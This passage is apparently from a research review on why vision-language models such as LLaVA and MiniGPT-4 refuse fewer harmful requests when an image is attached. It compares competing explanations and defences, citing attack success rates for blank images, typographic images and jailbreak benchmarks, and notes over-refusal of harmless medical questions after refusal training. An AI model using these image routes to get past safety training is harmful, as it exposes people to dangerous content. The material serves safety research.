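| LLaVA-1.5-13B | JailbreakLLMs | 3.03 | 1.82 | 12.42 | 16.29 | 14.77 |
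| ShareGPT4V | JailbreakLLMs | 10.23 | 8.33 | 19.32 | 23.86 | 24.24 |

The caption and the blank image separate the effect of a picture's information from the effect of having an image in the prompt. When a caption replaced the picture, keeping much of its information as text, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe replies to only 5.52% of the VLSafe requests. With a blank image, which carries none of that information, the rate was 56.87%. For this model and these requests, nearly all the loss of safety comes from the presence of an image, regardless of what it shows.

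Images weaken safety much less on JailbreakLLMs than on VLSafe. Adding the original image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate by about 60 points on VLSafe but by only 9 on JailbreakLLMs, and the other two models show a similar gap (31 against 9, and 53 against 9). If an image simply took the model outside the region where refusal works, both sets should have ended up with high unsafe rates. Instead, without an image, the JailbreakLLMs prompts were more likely than the VLSafe requests to get an unsafe reply, and with one they were less likely. Liu and colleagues don't explain this. The headline figure of 61.53% evidently depends on the requests as well as on the image.

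Their baseline also limits what the experiment can show about forgetting. Liu and colleagues describe the text-only versions as a test of the backbone, but they ran them on the finished multimodal models, whose weights visual instruction tuning had already changed, and didn't test Vicuna itself. The 60-point difference therefore measures only the safety lost when images are added to the input. The experiment could not have detected any loss of safety on text alone, and it doesn't rule out weight changes that matter only when an image is present.

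*The VLLM Safety Paradox* (2024) concludes that visual inputs, not catastrophic forgetting, cause the vulnerability. It compared the original backbones, Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 3, with the LLaVA-type models built on them, using pictures each paired with one harmful and one harmless instruction. The backbones' internal vectors for harmful and harmless instructions formed clearly separate groups. The multimodal models mostly kept this separation on text but lost much of it when the picture was included.

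However, a model can separate harmful from harmless requests and still answer the harmful ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B distinguished XSTest's safe and unsafe questions about as well as Vicuna-7B did, yet its answer rate on the unsafe ones was 17 points higher. The method may also exaggerate the effect of the image. For text, *The VLLM Safety Paradox* averaged the vectors over the words, but for multimodal input it averaged over the words and the image together. In LLaVA the image usually comes first, and each position draws only on earlier positions, so the hundreds of image vectors are identical for the harmful and the harmless instruction. Including them would shrink the difference between the two averages even if the model told the instructions apart perfectly.

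### Undoing the shift that an image causes

Liu and colleagues also examined the vector that the top layer produces at the last position of the prompt. They plotted these vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, prompts with an image formed separate clusters from prompts without one. The clusters were further apart on VLSafe than on JailbreakLLMs, and the safety loss was also larger on VLSafe.

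But separate clusters only show that the model processes the two kinds of input differently, as any model that can use an image must. Three of the five versions contained an image, so the analysis was likely to pick out the difference between image and no image whether or not it had anything to do with refusal. (Yang and colleagues report a correlation across models between the modality gap and safety, which is stronger evidence than clusters within one model.)

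A better test is to reverse the shift and see whether refusals return. Liu and colleagues assume that the vector h for a text x and an image img is an ideal vector h* plus some unwanted displacement:

h(x, img) = h*(x, img) + α[h(x, img′) − h(x)]

Here img′ is a meaningless image, such as a blank one, and h(x) is the vector for the text alone. The bracket is therefore the effect of adding an image that shows nothing, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that effect has leaked into the model's response to a real image. Writing h_o for the vector with the original image, h_c for the one with the meaningless image and h_t for the one with text alone, the equation rearranges to

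h* = h_o + α(h_t − h_c)

Their method, CMRM (Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation), applies this correction at the last position in every layer while the model runs, without further training. One version computes h_t − h_c afresh for each prompt. A cheaper version uses a single vector per layer, the main direction of those differences over a set of example prompts. (The paper's final formula subtracts this vector, which would push the model further from text. Its plots show the corrected vectors moving towards text, so the minus sign is presumably a slip.)

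On VLSafe with the original images, the per-prompt correction reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate from 61.53% to 3.15%, and the single vector reduced it to 5.41%. The model's ScienceQA score fell by about two points. A vector computed from VLSafe alone also reduced the unsafe rate on JailbreakLLMs from 21.52% to 6.06%, so the correction can work on prompts it wasn't computed from. An α of about 1 worked best. At 2, the vectors moved so far that the model's answers got worse.

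These large effects from a simple change show that LLaVA can still refuse most of these requests with an image in the prompt. They are weaker evidence about why it normally doesn't. When the input image is itself the meaningless one, h_o equals h_c, and with α = 1 the formula reduces to h* = h_t. The correction then replaces the vector with the one for text alone, and the model had already refused nearly all the text-only requests. With a photograph, the result is the text-only vector plus whatever the photograph adds beyond the meaningless image. For VLSafe's harmless pictures, that addition has little to do with the request.

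CMRM also seems to do more than undo the effect of the image. On JailbreakLLMs, 4.55% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's replies were unsafe with the per-prompt version, compared with 12.73% for text alone. For ShareGPT4V, the rates were 1.14% and 10.23%. A correction that only restored the model's behaviour on text should have produced rates close to the text-only ones. CMRM may also make the model refuse more in general, or make its answers less useful.

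A later retest supports the second possibility, at least for one model. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) applied CMRM to LLaVA-1.5-7B on other benchmarks. With generated pictures, attack success fell only from 77.3% to 73.8% on HADES, fell from 80.6% to 49.2% on MM-SafetyBench, and rose from 39.3% to 46.2% on RedTeam2K. The model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, dropped from 32.1 to 15.3. They ran the retest to show the advantages of a competing method, and their settings may not have suited CMRM, but their results differ too much from the original ones to dismiss.

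### Direction as well as distance

A large shift doesn't have to weaken refusal. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model refuses when w·h is above some threshold, where h is its internal vector at the end of the prompt and w is the direction in which refusal becomes more likely. If adding an image changes h to h + m, the score changes by w·m. This change is zero when m is perpendicular to w, however large m is. The model refuses less if w·m is negative and more if it is positive. Images being unfamiliar can explain why m is large, but it can't by itself explain why m would point away from refusal.

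An image might also make harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart, so that no threshold works well. *VLM-GUARD* (2025) argues that this happens and attributes it to the modality gap. It plotted LLaVA's vectors for "how to" questions, half of them harmful, with and without a blank image. The harmful and harmless questions were largely distinct in text alone but overlapped with the image. On 100 other harmful requests, the image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 15% to 34%. The image made little difference when the prompts were designed to defeat safety training (42% and 46%).

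*VLM-GUARD* finds the directions in the language model that best separate harmful from harmless questions, then uses them to push requests that appear harmful towards refusal. This reduced the rate from 34% to 6% with a blank image, but also from 15% to 4% on plain text and from 42% to 6% on text with the adversarial prompts. The method evidently strengthens refusal with or without images, so its success with images isn't specific evidence that images had blurred the distinction between harmful and harmless questions.

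Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, tried to measure the direction of the shift. They collected safe and unsafe requests with related images, then made a text version of each by replacing the image with a caption. For every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts from the internal vector whether a request is safe. In the middle layers, probes trained on text correctly classified about 90% of new text requests, but only about 60% of requests with images. With images, the probes mostly erred by labelling unsafe requests as safe. They did this for about 70% of the unsafe requests, while correctly labelling about 95% of the safe ones.

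The researchers call this "safety perception distortion". The image moves a harmful request into the region where the model represents harmless ones. In the simplified picture above, m would point against w.

Their other probe result suggests that images do more to blur safe and unsafe requests together than to shift all the vectors in one direction. If images had only shifted the vectors, a new probe trained on image inputs could have moved its boundary and recovered the original 90%. Zou and colleagues trained such probes, which reached only about 65%, recovering around 5 of the 30 lost points. The other 25 points stayed lost because safe and unsafe requests had become too mixed for a linear probe to separate.

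The mixing may have occurred because the model did not fully understand the requests. In many of them, the picture carried the harmful part, as when the text asks how to make "this product" and the image shows a bomb. The caption names the bomb, but a weak model given the picture may not identify it clearly or connect it with the question. A probe would then do badly because the model had missed part of the request, even if nothing was wrong with how it handles safety.

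To link the shift with behaviour, Zou and colleagues defined a safety direction as the average vector for safe text requests minus the average for unsafe ones. They then measured how closely the shift caused by an image aligned with that direction. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Blank images also shifted harmful requests towards the safe side. The researchers sorted the answered and refused requests by outcome, so the attack success rates of 100% and 0% for these groups were fixed in advance. The association is striking, but it does not show whether the shift caused the answers or whether both reflect something else, such as how obviously harmful each request was.

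Their correction, ShiftDC, removes only the part of m that lies along s and leaves the rest of the visual information alone:

x̂ = x_image − [(m·s) / ‖s‖²] s, where m = x_image − x_caption

Here x_image and x_caption are the vectors for the request with its image and with a caption, respectively. Multiplying both sides by s gives x̂·s = x_caption·s, so the corrected vector lies exactly as far along the safety direction as the captioned version does. LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success on FigStep, whose images contain written requests, fell from 62.4% to 8.5%, while its MM-Vet score barely changed (30.5 to 30.4). This preserves visual ability far better than CMRM did in the retest. But the correction works by having the model describe each image in words and then copying over how harmful that description appears. It confirms that putting the content into text restores refusals, as the out-of-distribution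 view predicts, but it doesn't show what had gone wrong with the image.

Results with generated pictures also count against the idea that images in general make requests appear safe. Zou and colleagues used MM-SafetyBench to compare text requests with versions that used generated pictures. With the pictures, attack success fell slightly for three of their five models, hardly changed for one and rose by 2.6 points for another. Pictures containing written words raised it by 19 to 25 points in all five. If any image made requests appear safe, the generated pictures should have had a similar effect, unless the models often failed to recognize what the pictures showed.

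Wei, Li and colleagues dispute the idea that the model stops recognising harm. They kept the harmful request in the text, so the image couldn't hide its meaning, and sorted the requests into harmless ones, harmful ones the model refused and harmful ones it answered. Linear probes separated the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about legality or risk, so the model apparently recognised the harm even when it answered.

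This result favours one version of the out-of-distribution view over another. It counts against the claim that images make harmful requests pass for harmless ones, at least when the words are explicit. It fits the claim that an image moves a request somewhere the refusal response doesn't reach. Wei, Li and colleagues took the direction from the average refused request to the average answered one and measured how far each image moved the model along it. Images moved the requests that the model went on to answer further than those it refused, and barely moved harmless requests at all. When the researchers artificially pushed refused requests along the same direction, the model answered between 67.7% and 80.1% of them. That is causal evidence about the direction, though they chose it precisely because it separates refusals from answers. The near-zero movement for harmless requests is more informative,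 because an effect of unfamiliar images alone should have moved harmless requests too. (*MMAligner* uses interventions of its own to test whether the refusal mechanism survives.)

### How far the blank-image argument reaches

The blank image is the strongest evidence for the out-of-distribution view because it rules out many other explanations. It can't contain a harmful instruction, give the request an innocent context or confuse the model about what is being asked. Several groups have found that adding one makes LLaVA-1.5-7B comply with more harmful requests. Besides the results from Liu and colleagues and *VLM-GUARD*, Wei, Li and colleagues report that a blank image raised the model's attack success rate on HADES by 28 points, and Zhang and colleagues measured an increase of 39 points on a different set of requests.

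The success of an attack depends on what the image shows as well as on whether there is one. When Wei, Li and colleagues covered harmful pictures with noise and then reduced the noise in steps, attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B succeeded more often at each step. Pictures that matched the request more closely also had a stronger effect.

A blank image can add hundreds of vectors to the prompt, so its effect on refusals might come from the added length. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B, which becomes stricter when an image is attached. They gave it harmless requests that sound dangerous and added either a large blank image (2,304 tokens) or about the same amount of irrelevant text. The model refused 54% of the requests on their own, 54% with the extra text and 86% with the image. Length therefore doesn't explain the effect in that model, though nobody has shown that the same holds for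 the loss of refusals in LLaVA.

The argument is much weaker for models other than LLaVA. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank canvas raised Pixtral-12B's attack success rate from 48% to 81%, a loss of safety as large as LLaVA's. But the canvas made no significant difference to Qwen2.5-VL-7B (4% to 7%) or InternVL3-8B (5% to 2%), and it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate from 18% to 0%. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models and found that a blank image changed the refusal rate on direct harmful requests by less than 4 percentage points in seven of them. Two of the others refused less often, by at most 7.4 points, and one refused more often.

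Some models show no loss of safety when given images, and a defender of the view can reasonably reply that their developers probably included images in safety training. Models that become stricter need another explanation, because a gap in safety training can't by itself make a model refuse harmless questions more often. They may have learned from later safety training that images signal risk. Zhang and colleagues compared three generations of Qwen vision models and found that a blank image raised refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests by 8, 1 and 28 points, from oldest to newest. Only the 28-point increase was statistically significant. That increase suggests something the newest model learned, rather than a general effect of unfamiliar vectors.

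What the models learned during visual training could equally explain the loss of safety in LLaVA and Pixtral. A blank image is outside what the backbone's safety training covered, but it is still an image. If visual training taught a model to answer whenever it receives an image, a blank one would trigger that behavior too and produce the same results.

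## The case that training teaches models to comply when an image is present

Visual instruction data almost always pair an image with a helpful answer. A language model trained on hundreds of thousands of these examples learns to describe photos and read charts, but it may also learn to answer whenever a prompt includes an image. The model could still refuse harmful text-only requests, because this habit would only take effect when an image is present.

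Suppose a backbone gives each request a refusal score s and refuses when s is above a threshold τ. Visual training adds a push towards answering, b, which applies only when there is an image:

refuse if s − b·I > τ, where I is 1 with an image and 0 without

The model handles text-only requests as before, but when an image is present it answers every request whose score lies between τ and τ + b, even if it detects the harm. Training on a single question about a picture of a bus barely raises b. But each training step changes weights in proportion to the activations that feed into them, so the weights fed by activations common to all image prompts shift slightly in the same direction every time. If developers later train the model to refuse harmful image requests, b could shrink, or turn negative and make the model stricter with images than without.

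### Signs of the habit outside safety

Early work on hallucination found the same gap in the training data. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP did worse on "negative" instructions, which refer to things the picture doesn't show. LLaVA's performance fell the most. The paper pointed out that the models' training data contained no negative instructions.

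Newer models also answer image questions that they should correct or decline. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) tested questions with false premises, questions the image can't settle, impossible tasks and unsafe requests. GPT-5 handled 95% of the unsafe requests correctly but only 25% of the impossible tasks, so learning to refuse unsafe requests doesn't remove the wider tendency to answer. Training on 1,300 examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average from 29% to 91%. The paper has no text-only comparison, so these models may answer too readily whether or not an image is present.

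Zhang and colleagues found that adding a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate by 39 points, and that no reply changed from harmful to safe. The text-only reply to a phishing request began with a warning that this was illegal and then answered, while the reply with the blank image began "Here is a detailed guide:".

They also found that adding a mention of "any file attached" to Gemini 2.5 Flash's system message, with no image present, raised its refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions from 24% to 40%. This is the opposite of a compliance habit, but unfamiliar image vectors can't explain it because there was no image. Models can evidently learn to respond to the form of a request.

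### Teaching refusal with harmless questions

If a habit of complying blocks a working refusal mechanism, training on examples of refusal should restore safety even if the examples contain nothing harmful. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, after checking which features of ordinary safety data matter.

They started with VLGuard, an image safety dataset built by Zong and colleagues, and mixed its 2,000 examples with 5,000 ordinary ones from LLaVA's instruction data. They then trained four LLaVA-type models with LoRA on several altered versions:

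- two-turn conversations split into single turns
- the harmless questions removed
- the pictures replaced with random harmless ones
- the detailed refusals replaced with one stock sentence
- the reasons for refusing replaced with irrelevant ones
- the 5,000 ordinary examples removed

Every version reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 96.37% to 0.18% or less, and on FigStep from 100% to zero. Results were similar for the other models, except LLaVA-NeXT with a Llama 3 backbone, which still failed on 38.4% of FigStep after training with random pictures. Without the ordinary examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only 52% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 77.2% with them.

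These versions still paired refusals with harmful requests. For the main experiment, the researchers instead took 2,000 harmless questions from LLaVA-Med, a set of conversations about biomedical images, and replaced each answer with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". They left out the full stop and the end-of-reply marker, so the model learned to begin a refusal but had to continue it on its own. They again added 5,000 ordinary examples, so refusals made up 28.57% of the data. The table gives percentages before and after training.

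| Model | MM-SafetyBench attack success | FigStep attack success | XSTest, safe questions answered | XSTest, unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 96.37 → 5.60 | 100.00 → 0.20 | 92.0 → 90.4 | 75.5 → 82.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 97.80 → 1.79 | 99.80 → 0.00 | 90.0 → 90.4 | 84.5 → 90.5 |
| Yi-VL-6B | 93.51 → 3.57 | 99.60 → 3.20 | 95.2 → 89.2 | 41.5 → 67.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 99.88 → 2.61 | 100.00 → 0.00 | 94.8 → 91.2 | 58.5 → 65.5 |

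Wang and colleagues conclude that these models still had the ability to refuse, but that visual instruction tuning had biased them towards complying instead. Their main argument is that the new refusals were selective. A model that could not recognise harm in images should have refused about 28.57% of all requests, which would have left attack success near 70% and cut scores on ordinary visual tasks by 15% to 20%. Instead, attacks almost stopped working, while LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on ScienceQA's image questions fell only from 70.12% to 68.02%. The model also gave fitting reasons for refusing that were not in the new data. When shown a picture captioned "chemical weapons", it replied that developing them is illegal and immoral.

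### How selective were the refusals?

A model could be selective without judging harm if it learned which questions resemble the medical ones. The researchers' own results give this some support. On MMInstruct, a set of ordinary image questions, the share that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered fell from 100% to 88.4%, and the 13B model's share fell to 85.9%. After VLGuard training, both models still answered about 99%. The researchers suspect that the many requests for image descriptions in LLaVA-Med caused the drop, and they call the poor results on such requests the study's major limitation.

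A variant in the supplement is more damaging to the argument. The researchers took the refused questions from LLaVA's own instruction data, so the refused and answered examples were of the same kind. Adding refusals still improved safety, but by less, and ScienceQA accuracy fell by around 15%, about what they had expected from a model that could not recognize harm. Some of the selectivity in the main experiment therefore probably came from the medical questions being easy to distinguish from the others.

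The scoring may also overstate how well the method works. It counts any reply with a stock refusal phrase as safe, and the training taught the model such a phrase. The sample replies include refusals to discuss a persistent headache with fever and the signs of arthritis. Both requests come from the attack benchmarks, so refusing them counts as a success, though a user would probably want an answer. Harmless requests written in the same format as the attacks would have been a useful control. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that refusals learned in safety training can depend on superficial wording rather than harm.

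Wang and colleagues also admit that their method does little for text-only safety. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 82.0% of XSTest's unsafe questions after their training, compared with 96.5% after VLGuard training. They attribute this to the lack of safety content in their data. The training would also do little for text-only safety if it only removed a habit of complying when an image is present, since that habit never affected text-only answers. But Yi-VL-6B's refusals of unsafe text rose by 25.5 percentage points, so the training must have done more than remove that habit in Yi-VL-6B.

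Refusals were much less effective when the researchers mixed them into LLaVA's original visual instruction tuning. When refusals equaled 2% of the dataset, attack success on MM-SafetyBench fell from 96.36% to 58.93%, and raising the share to 5% did not lower it further (60.12%). Attack success on FigStep stayed above 99% in both cases. The 2% run used about 13,000 refusals, more than six times as many as the later repair, which suggests that their share of the data matters more than their number. However, the two experiments also differed in learning rate, number of passes over the data, and whether they used LoRA.

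### Forgetting that is partly a change in output habits

Multimodal models show the same "spurious forgetting" that Zheng and colleagues found in text models, and much of it seems to be a change in how the model tends to answer. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-OneVision on five tasks in turn and tracked its average score on eight other benchmarks, which measured skills rather than safety. When they trained the whole model, the average fell from 76% to 63% after a counting task, then rose to 74% after training on medical image questions. The medical data gave the model no practice on the benchmarks, so it must have kept most of what it seemed to have forgotten.

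The researchers suspected that counting had taught the model to produce numbers whatever the question. To test this, they had it caption 100 pictures and computed

B = average of max p(v | image, caption so far), over all v in a list of 38 number words and digits

with the average taken over every position in every caption. Across training steps and methods, a higher B went with a lower benchmark score (a rank correlation of −0.84). Asked to describe a pair of knitted boots, one version of the model replied that there were two boots, grey and orange. It still recognised the boots, but it had turned a description into a count. B fell again during the medical training, as the scores recovered.

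The change in output came mostly from the last few layers. When Zhu and colleagues froze the last five of the model's 28 layers, it learned the new tasks about as well and avoided much of the drop, which supports this explanation. Some of the drop remained, so a changed habit may not account for all of the loss.

By analogy, visual instruction tuning could make a model more likely to answer instead of refusing, without erasing what it knows about harm. But for this explanation to hold, the compliance habit has to stay mostly confined to prompts with images. The counting habit spread to other image tasks, and the study didn't test whether it also spread to text.

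*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer parallel. The researchers asked five models the same harmful questions about the same images, requesting either a written answer or "grounding", meaning a point or box marking the answer in the picture. One question asked which object to put on a conveyor belt to injure someone. Average refusal rates were 31 to 59 percentage points lower for grounding on all three benchmarks. The image was the same in both cases, so its unfamiliarity can't explain the gap. Shayegani and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to refuse in text, while grounding data teach them to return coordinates.

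On a benchmark of questions that invite stereotypes, VisionReasoner-7B's written reasoning favoured refusal for 64.5% of requests, but the model still marked a target in the image for more than 99%. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on written refusals of harmful questions lowered its refusal rate on grounding requests from 4.9–15.0% to 3.0% or less. Training it on refusals in the grounding format raised refusal rates for both kinds of output. The grounding training set had 100 refusal examples and the written set had only 20, but those 20 were enough to raise written refusals on two of the three benchmarks.

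Shayegani and colleagues call this "mismatched generalization", the term that the out-of-distribution view uses for images. The two views are hard to keep from overlapping because, if a model's training never pairs refusals with a certain kind of input or output, its safety training has a gap there, and its other training may teach it to comply in those cases.

### What each view predicts

The compliance habit only partly fits each explanation, overwritten weights or unfamiliar inputs. Like weight forgetting, it requires a change in the weights, while the refusal mechanism stays intact, as in the out-of-distribution view. But by the end of visual instruction tuning, images are familiar to the model, which has learned to treat them as prompts to answer.

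If training teaches models to comply when an image is present, even a blank image could trigger that compliance. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) used a blank image to simulate text-only input when comparing multimodal models with their backbones, so some of the safety loss it reports for text-only input may come from the presence of an image.

The table shows what each view predicts when it is the only cause.

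| Test | Weight forgetting | Out-of-distribution input | Compliance habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only requests after visual training | Fewer refusals | No change | Little change |
| Requests with images, frozen backbone | No loss | Large loss | Small loss |
| Requests with images, tuned backbone | Loss similar to that on text | Loss similar to a frozen model's, or smaller as images become familiar | Much larger loss than in a frozen model |
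| Repair with text-only refusals | Works for text and images | Does little for images | Does little for images |
| Repair with refusals of harmless image questions | Does little if refusal was erased | Does little, because no example links a harmful image to refusal | Works for images |

The results of Wang and colleagues fit the last row best, but they don't exclude the out-of-distribution view, because harmless refusals could also teach the model to connect image inputs in general with a refusal mechanism that had never covered them. Text-only refusals failed to repair LLaVA's behaviour on FigStep, which counts against simple forgetting but fits both of the other views.

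When Zong and colleagues removed 247 harmful samples from some 665,000 training examples, the drop of about 15 points on FigStep was hard to explain by a habit of complying alone. The removal barely changed the proportion of refusals in the data, so a habit that depends only on that proportion should have stayed just as strong.

Models with a frozen backbone are the clearest test of whether safety loss comes from a learned habit of complying or from unfamiliar inputs, because training can't store the habit in frozen weights. If the habit is the cause, these models should lose only a little safety. Some loss is still expected because the trained connector could push the unchanged backbone towards answering.

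## Does safety fall when the backbone is frozen?

Freezing the backbone leaves its safety-trained weights unchanged, so if the model stops refusing a request when a picture is added, overwritten weights can't be the cause.

In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested frozen and tuned models on the same 750 requests from the HADES benchmark, each with a matching picture. The requests cover five areas (violence, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse) with 50 keywords per area, and GPT-4 wrote three requests for each keyword. The text always contained the whole request.

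Every instruction was given to the original backbone and to the multimodal model, which was tested with text only, with a blank image, and with the harmful picture. The table shows the percentage of replies that the classifier Beaver-Dam-7B labelled harmful.

| Model | Backbone | Backbone training | Original backbone | Text only | Blank image | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Frozen | 0.13 | 2.80 | 8.80 | 23.47 |
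| MiniGPT-v2 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | LoRA | 0.13 | 8.67 | 34.00 | 43.87 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna-7B | Full fine-tuning | 28.93 | 26.13 | 54.13 | 68.13 |

These are attack success rates, so a rise means a loss of safety. The next table splits that loss into text-side and image-side parts, in percentage points, using the harmful pictures for the image side.

| Model | Text-side loss | Image-side loss | Total |
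|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (frozen) | 2.67 | 20.67 | 23.34 |
| MiniGPT-v2 (LoRA) | 8.54 | 35.20 | 43.74 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (full) | −2.80 | 42.00 | 39.20 |

MiniGPT-4 gave 21 harmful replies to the 750 instructions as text alone and 176 when the harmful pictures came with them. Its backbone had the same weights both times, so overwritten weights can't fully explain why multimodal models lose safety.

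The frozen model's text-side loss of 2.67 points should have been zero, since the same weights were processing the same words. The original Llama-2 gave one harmful reply and MiniGPT-4 gave 21, too large a difference to be explained by random sampling. The most likely cause is a different system message or prompt format, though different generation settings or classifier errors could also contribute. The other text-side figures could contain an error of similar size. LLaVA's −2.80 is about that size, so it's not good evidence that visual training made the model safer on text. MiniGPT-v2's 8.54 is harder to attribute to such an error, especially as Zong and colleagues found a rise of 19 points in the same model on AdvBench.

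### How much smaller is the frozen model's loss?

Li and colleagues conclude that the more parameters training changes, the less safety survives. The best comparison is between MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-v2, because they share a backbone. LLaVA's backbone, Vicuna, already answered 29% of the requests harmfully before anyone added images, so its totals start from a very different baseline. In percentage points, the image-side safety loss in MiniGPT-v2, which was trained with LoRA, is 1.7 times that in MiniGPT-4, whose backbone was frozen.

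The blank-image column shows that adding a blank image raised the frozen model's rate by 6.00 points and the LoRA model's by 25.33. Replacing the blank image with a harmful picture added another 14.67 points in the frozen model and 9.87 in the LoRA model. The LoRA model's extra loss of safety therefore comes entirely from the mere presence of an image, as we would expect from a compliance habit.

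However, percentage points can mislead when one model starts close to zero. In the threshold model of the compliance habit (refuse if s − b·I > τ), the number of replies that flip depends on how many requests initially scored near the threshold. A backbone that refuses nearly everything by a wide margin could undergo the same reduction in score as a weaker one and still lose fewer refusals.

Odds allow for this, at the price of an assumption. Suppose the scores s follow a logistic curve with centre μ and spread σ. The probability p of an answer then satisfies

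log[p / (1 − p)] = (τ + b·I − μ) / σ

Adding an image changes the left-hand side by b/σ wherever the model started, so the image multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by a fixed factor, exp(b/σ). Treating each harmful reply as an answer gives these factors for the three models:

| Model | Blank image | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (frozen) | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| MiniGPT-v2 (LoRA) | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (full) | 3.3 | 6.0 |

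On this scale, the blank image affected the frozen model as much as LLaVA, and the harmful pictures affected the frozen model more than any other model. The frozen model's factors are based on only 21 harmful replies to text, and chance could account for its differences from MiniGPT-v2 in both columns. The logistic curve may also be wrong. But Li and colleagues' ranking, with the frozen model least affected, depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. The frozen model clearly loses safety on either scale, but it is much less certain that tuning the backbone makes the image-side loss larger.

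### What else differs between the models

MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-v2 differ in their connectors, image processing and training data, as well as in whether the backbone was frozen. MiniGPT-v2 might have lost more safety because it was trained on more examples of questions with helpful answers, or because of how its connector presents images. Comparing the two models can't separate these possibilities from the effect of LoRA.

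The models may also differ in how well they understand pictures. MiniGPT-4 scored 27.6% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, according to figures Lee and colleagues collected in their work on GLM-5.2. Guessing would score about 26%. A model might resist harmful pictures simply because it interprets them poorly, which could make models with frozen backbones look safer than they would be with better vision.

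Weak vision can't explain all of MiniGPT-4's results, though. Harmful pictures produced well over twice as many harmful replies as the blank image, so the model must have used some information from them. Across 150 requests in the self-harm category, it gave no harmful replies with a blank image and 14 with the harmful pictures.

Weak vision could also lower the attack success rate without the model refusing. If the model rambles because the image confuses it, or describes the picture without addressing the request, the classifier will probably count the reply as harmless. Images could therefore reduce MiniGPT-4's refusals by more than they increase its harmful replies.

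BLIP-2, the best-known design with a frozen backbone, is a poor test of whether freezing preserves safety. It uses the language models OPT and FlanT5, which were not trained to refuse harmful requests and so had little safety to lose. A better test requires a backbone that reliably refuses harmful text requests, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### What a connector can change by itself

MiniGPT-4's loss on images may come from unfamiliar vectors, or from a connector that learned to push the backbone towards answering.

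It's easy to see how a connector could learn to do that. The last step of a typical connector is a linear layer, which turns its internal vector u for one patch of the image into

z = Wu + c

The offset c is the same for every patch of every image. Training lowers −log p(answer | image, question), and the error signal reaches c from every image position in every example. If every example has a helpful answer, training moves c in whatever direction makes the frozen backbone more likely to give one. The offset then works like a standing instruction, made of vectors instead of words, that comes with every image, even a blank one.

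Training a connector can change what a frozen model does, as GLM-5.2's loss of its written reasoning showed. The change was more drastic in Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, which *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes. Its engineers first trained the speech encoder and connector on transcription for 50,000 steps, using about two million hours of recorded speech, with the language model frozen. After that stage, the system could only transcribe when given speech, even though its language model was a finished chat model that could follow many kinds of written instructions and none of that model's weights had changed.

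Unfamiliar inputs can also cause failures in a frozen model that nothing in its training encouraged. Lee and colleagues trained their connector only on single images, then tested GLM-5.2 on questions with several images. The model gave no answer that the scoring program could read in 44.5% of its responses, compared with 1.7% when the same questions came without images. This failure concerns the form of an answer, not safety, but it shows that images outside the range of training can break a well-established behaviour while the weights stay fixed.

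Even so, the image vectors in that model already held most of the information about what the picture showed when they entered the backbone, although their average was almost perpendicular to the average text vector at that point. Lee and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the connector's output to distinguish patches showing an object from patches of background. It scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and using vectors from any of the 78 backbone layers instead added at most 0.03. An image's vectors can therefore lie far from text vectors and still carry information about its content. If refusal fails on such an image, the information may be present but in a form that doesn't trigger refusal.

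Either cause could explain why MiniGPT-4 gives harmful replies more often with a blank image. The two causes are harder to tell apart than changed and unchanged backbone weights, because every working multimodal model needs a trained connector.

### Llama 3.2 Vision

Llama 3.2 Vision would be a more modern test if its language model stayed frozen throughout training. Meta froze it during adapter training and supervised training on images, but its documents are less explicit about the later stages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says that preference training came next, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The paper says this stage trained "the vision adapters" but doesn't repeat that the language model was frozen. A last round of preference training used a small set of carefully chosen answers.

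That paper describes models still in development. Meta's announcement of the released models doesn't mention freezing during post-training either. But Meta offers them as drop-in replacements for the Llama 3.1 text models, which would be hard to justify if post-training had altered the text model. The backbone therefore very probably stayed frozen throughout. Anyone could check by comparing the language weights in the released vision model with those in its text-only counterpart.

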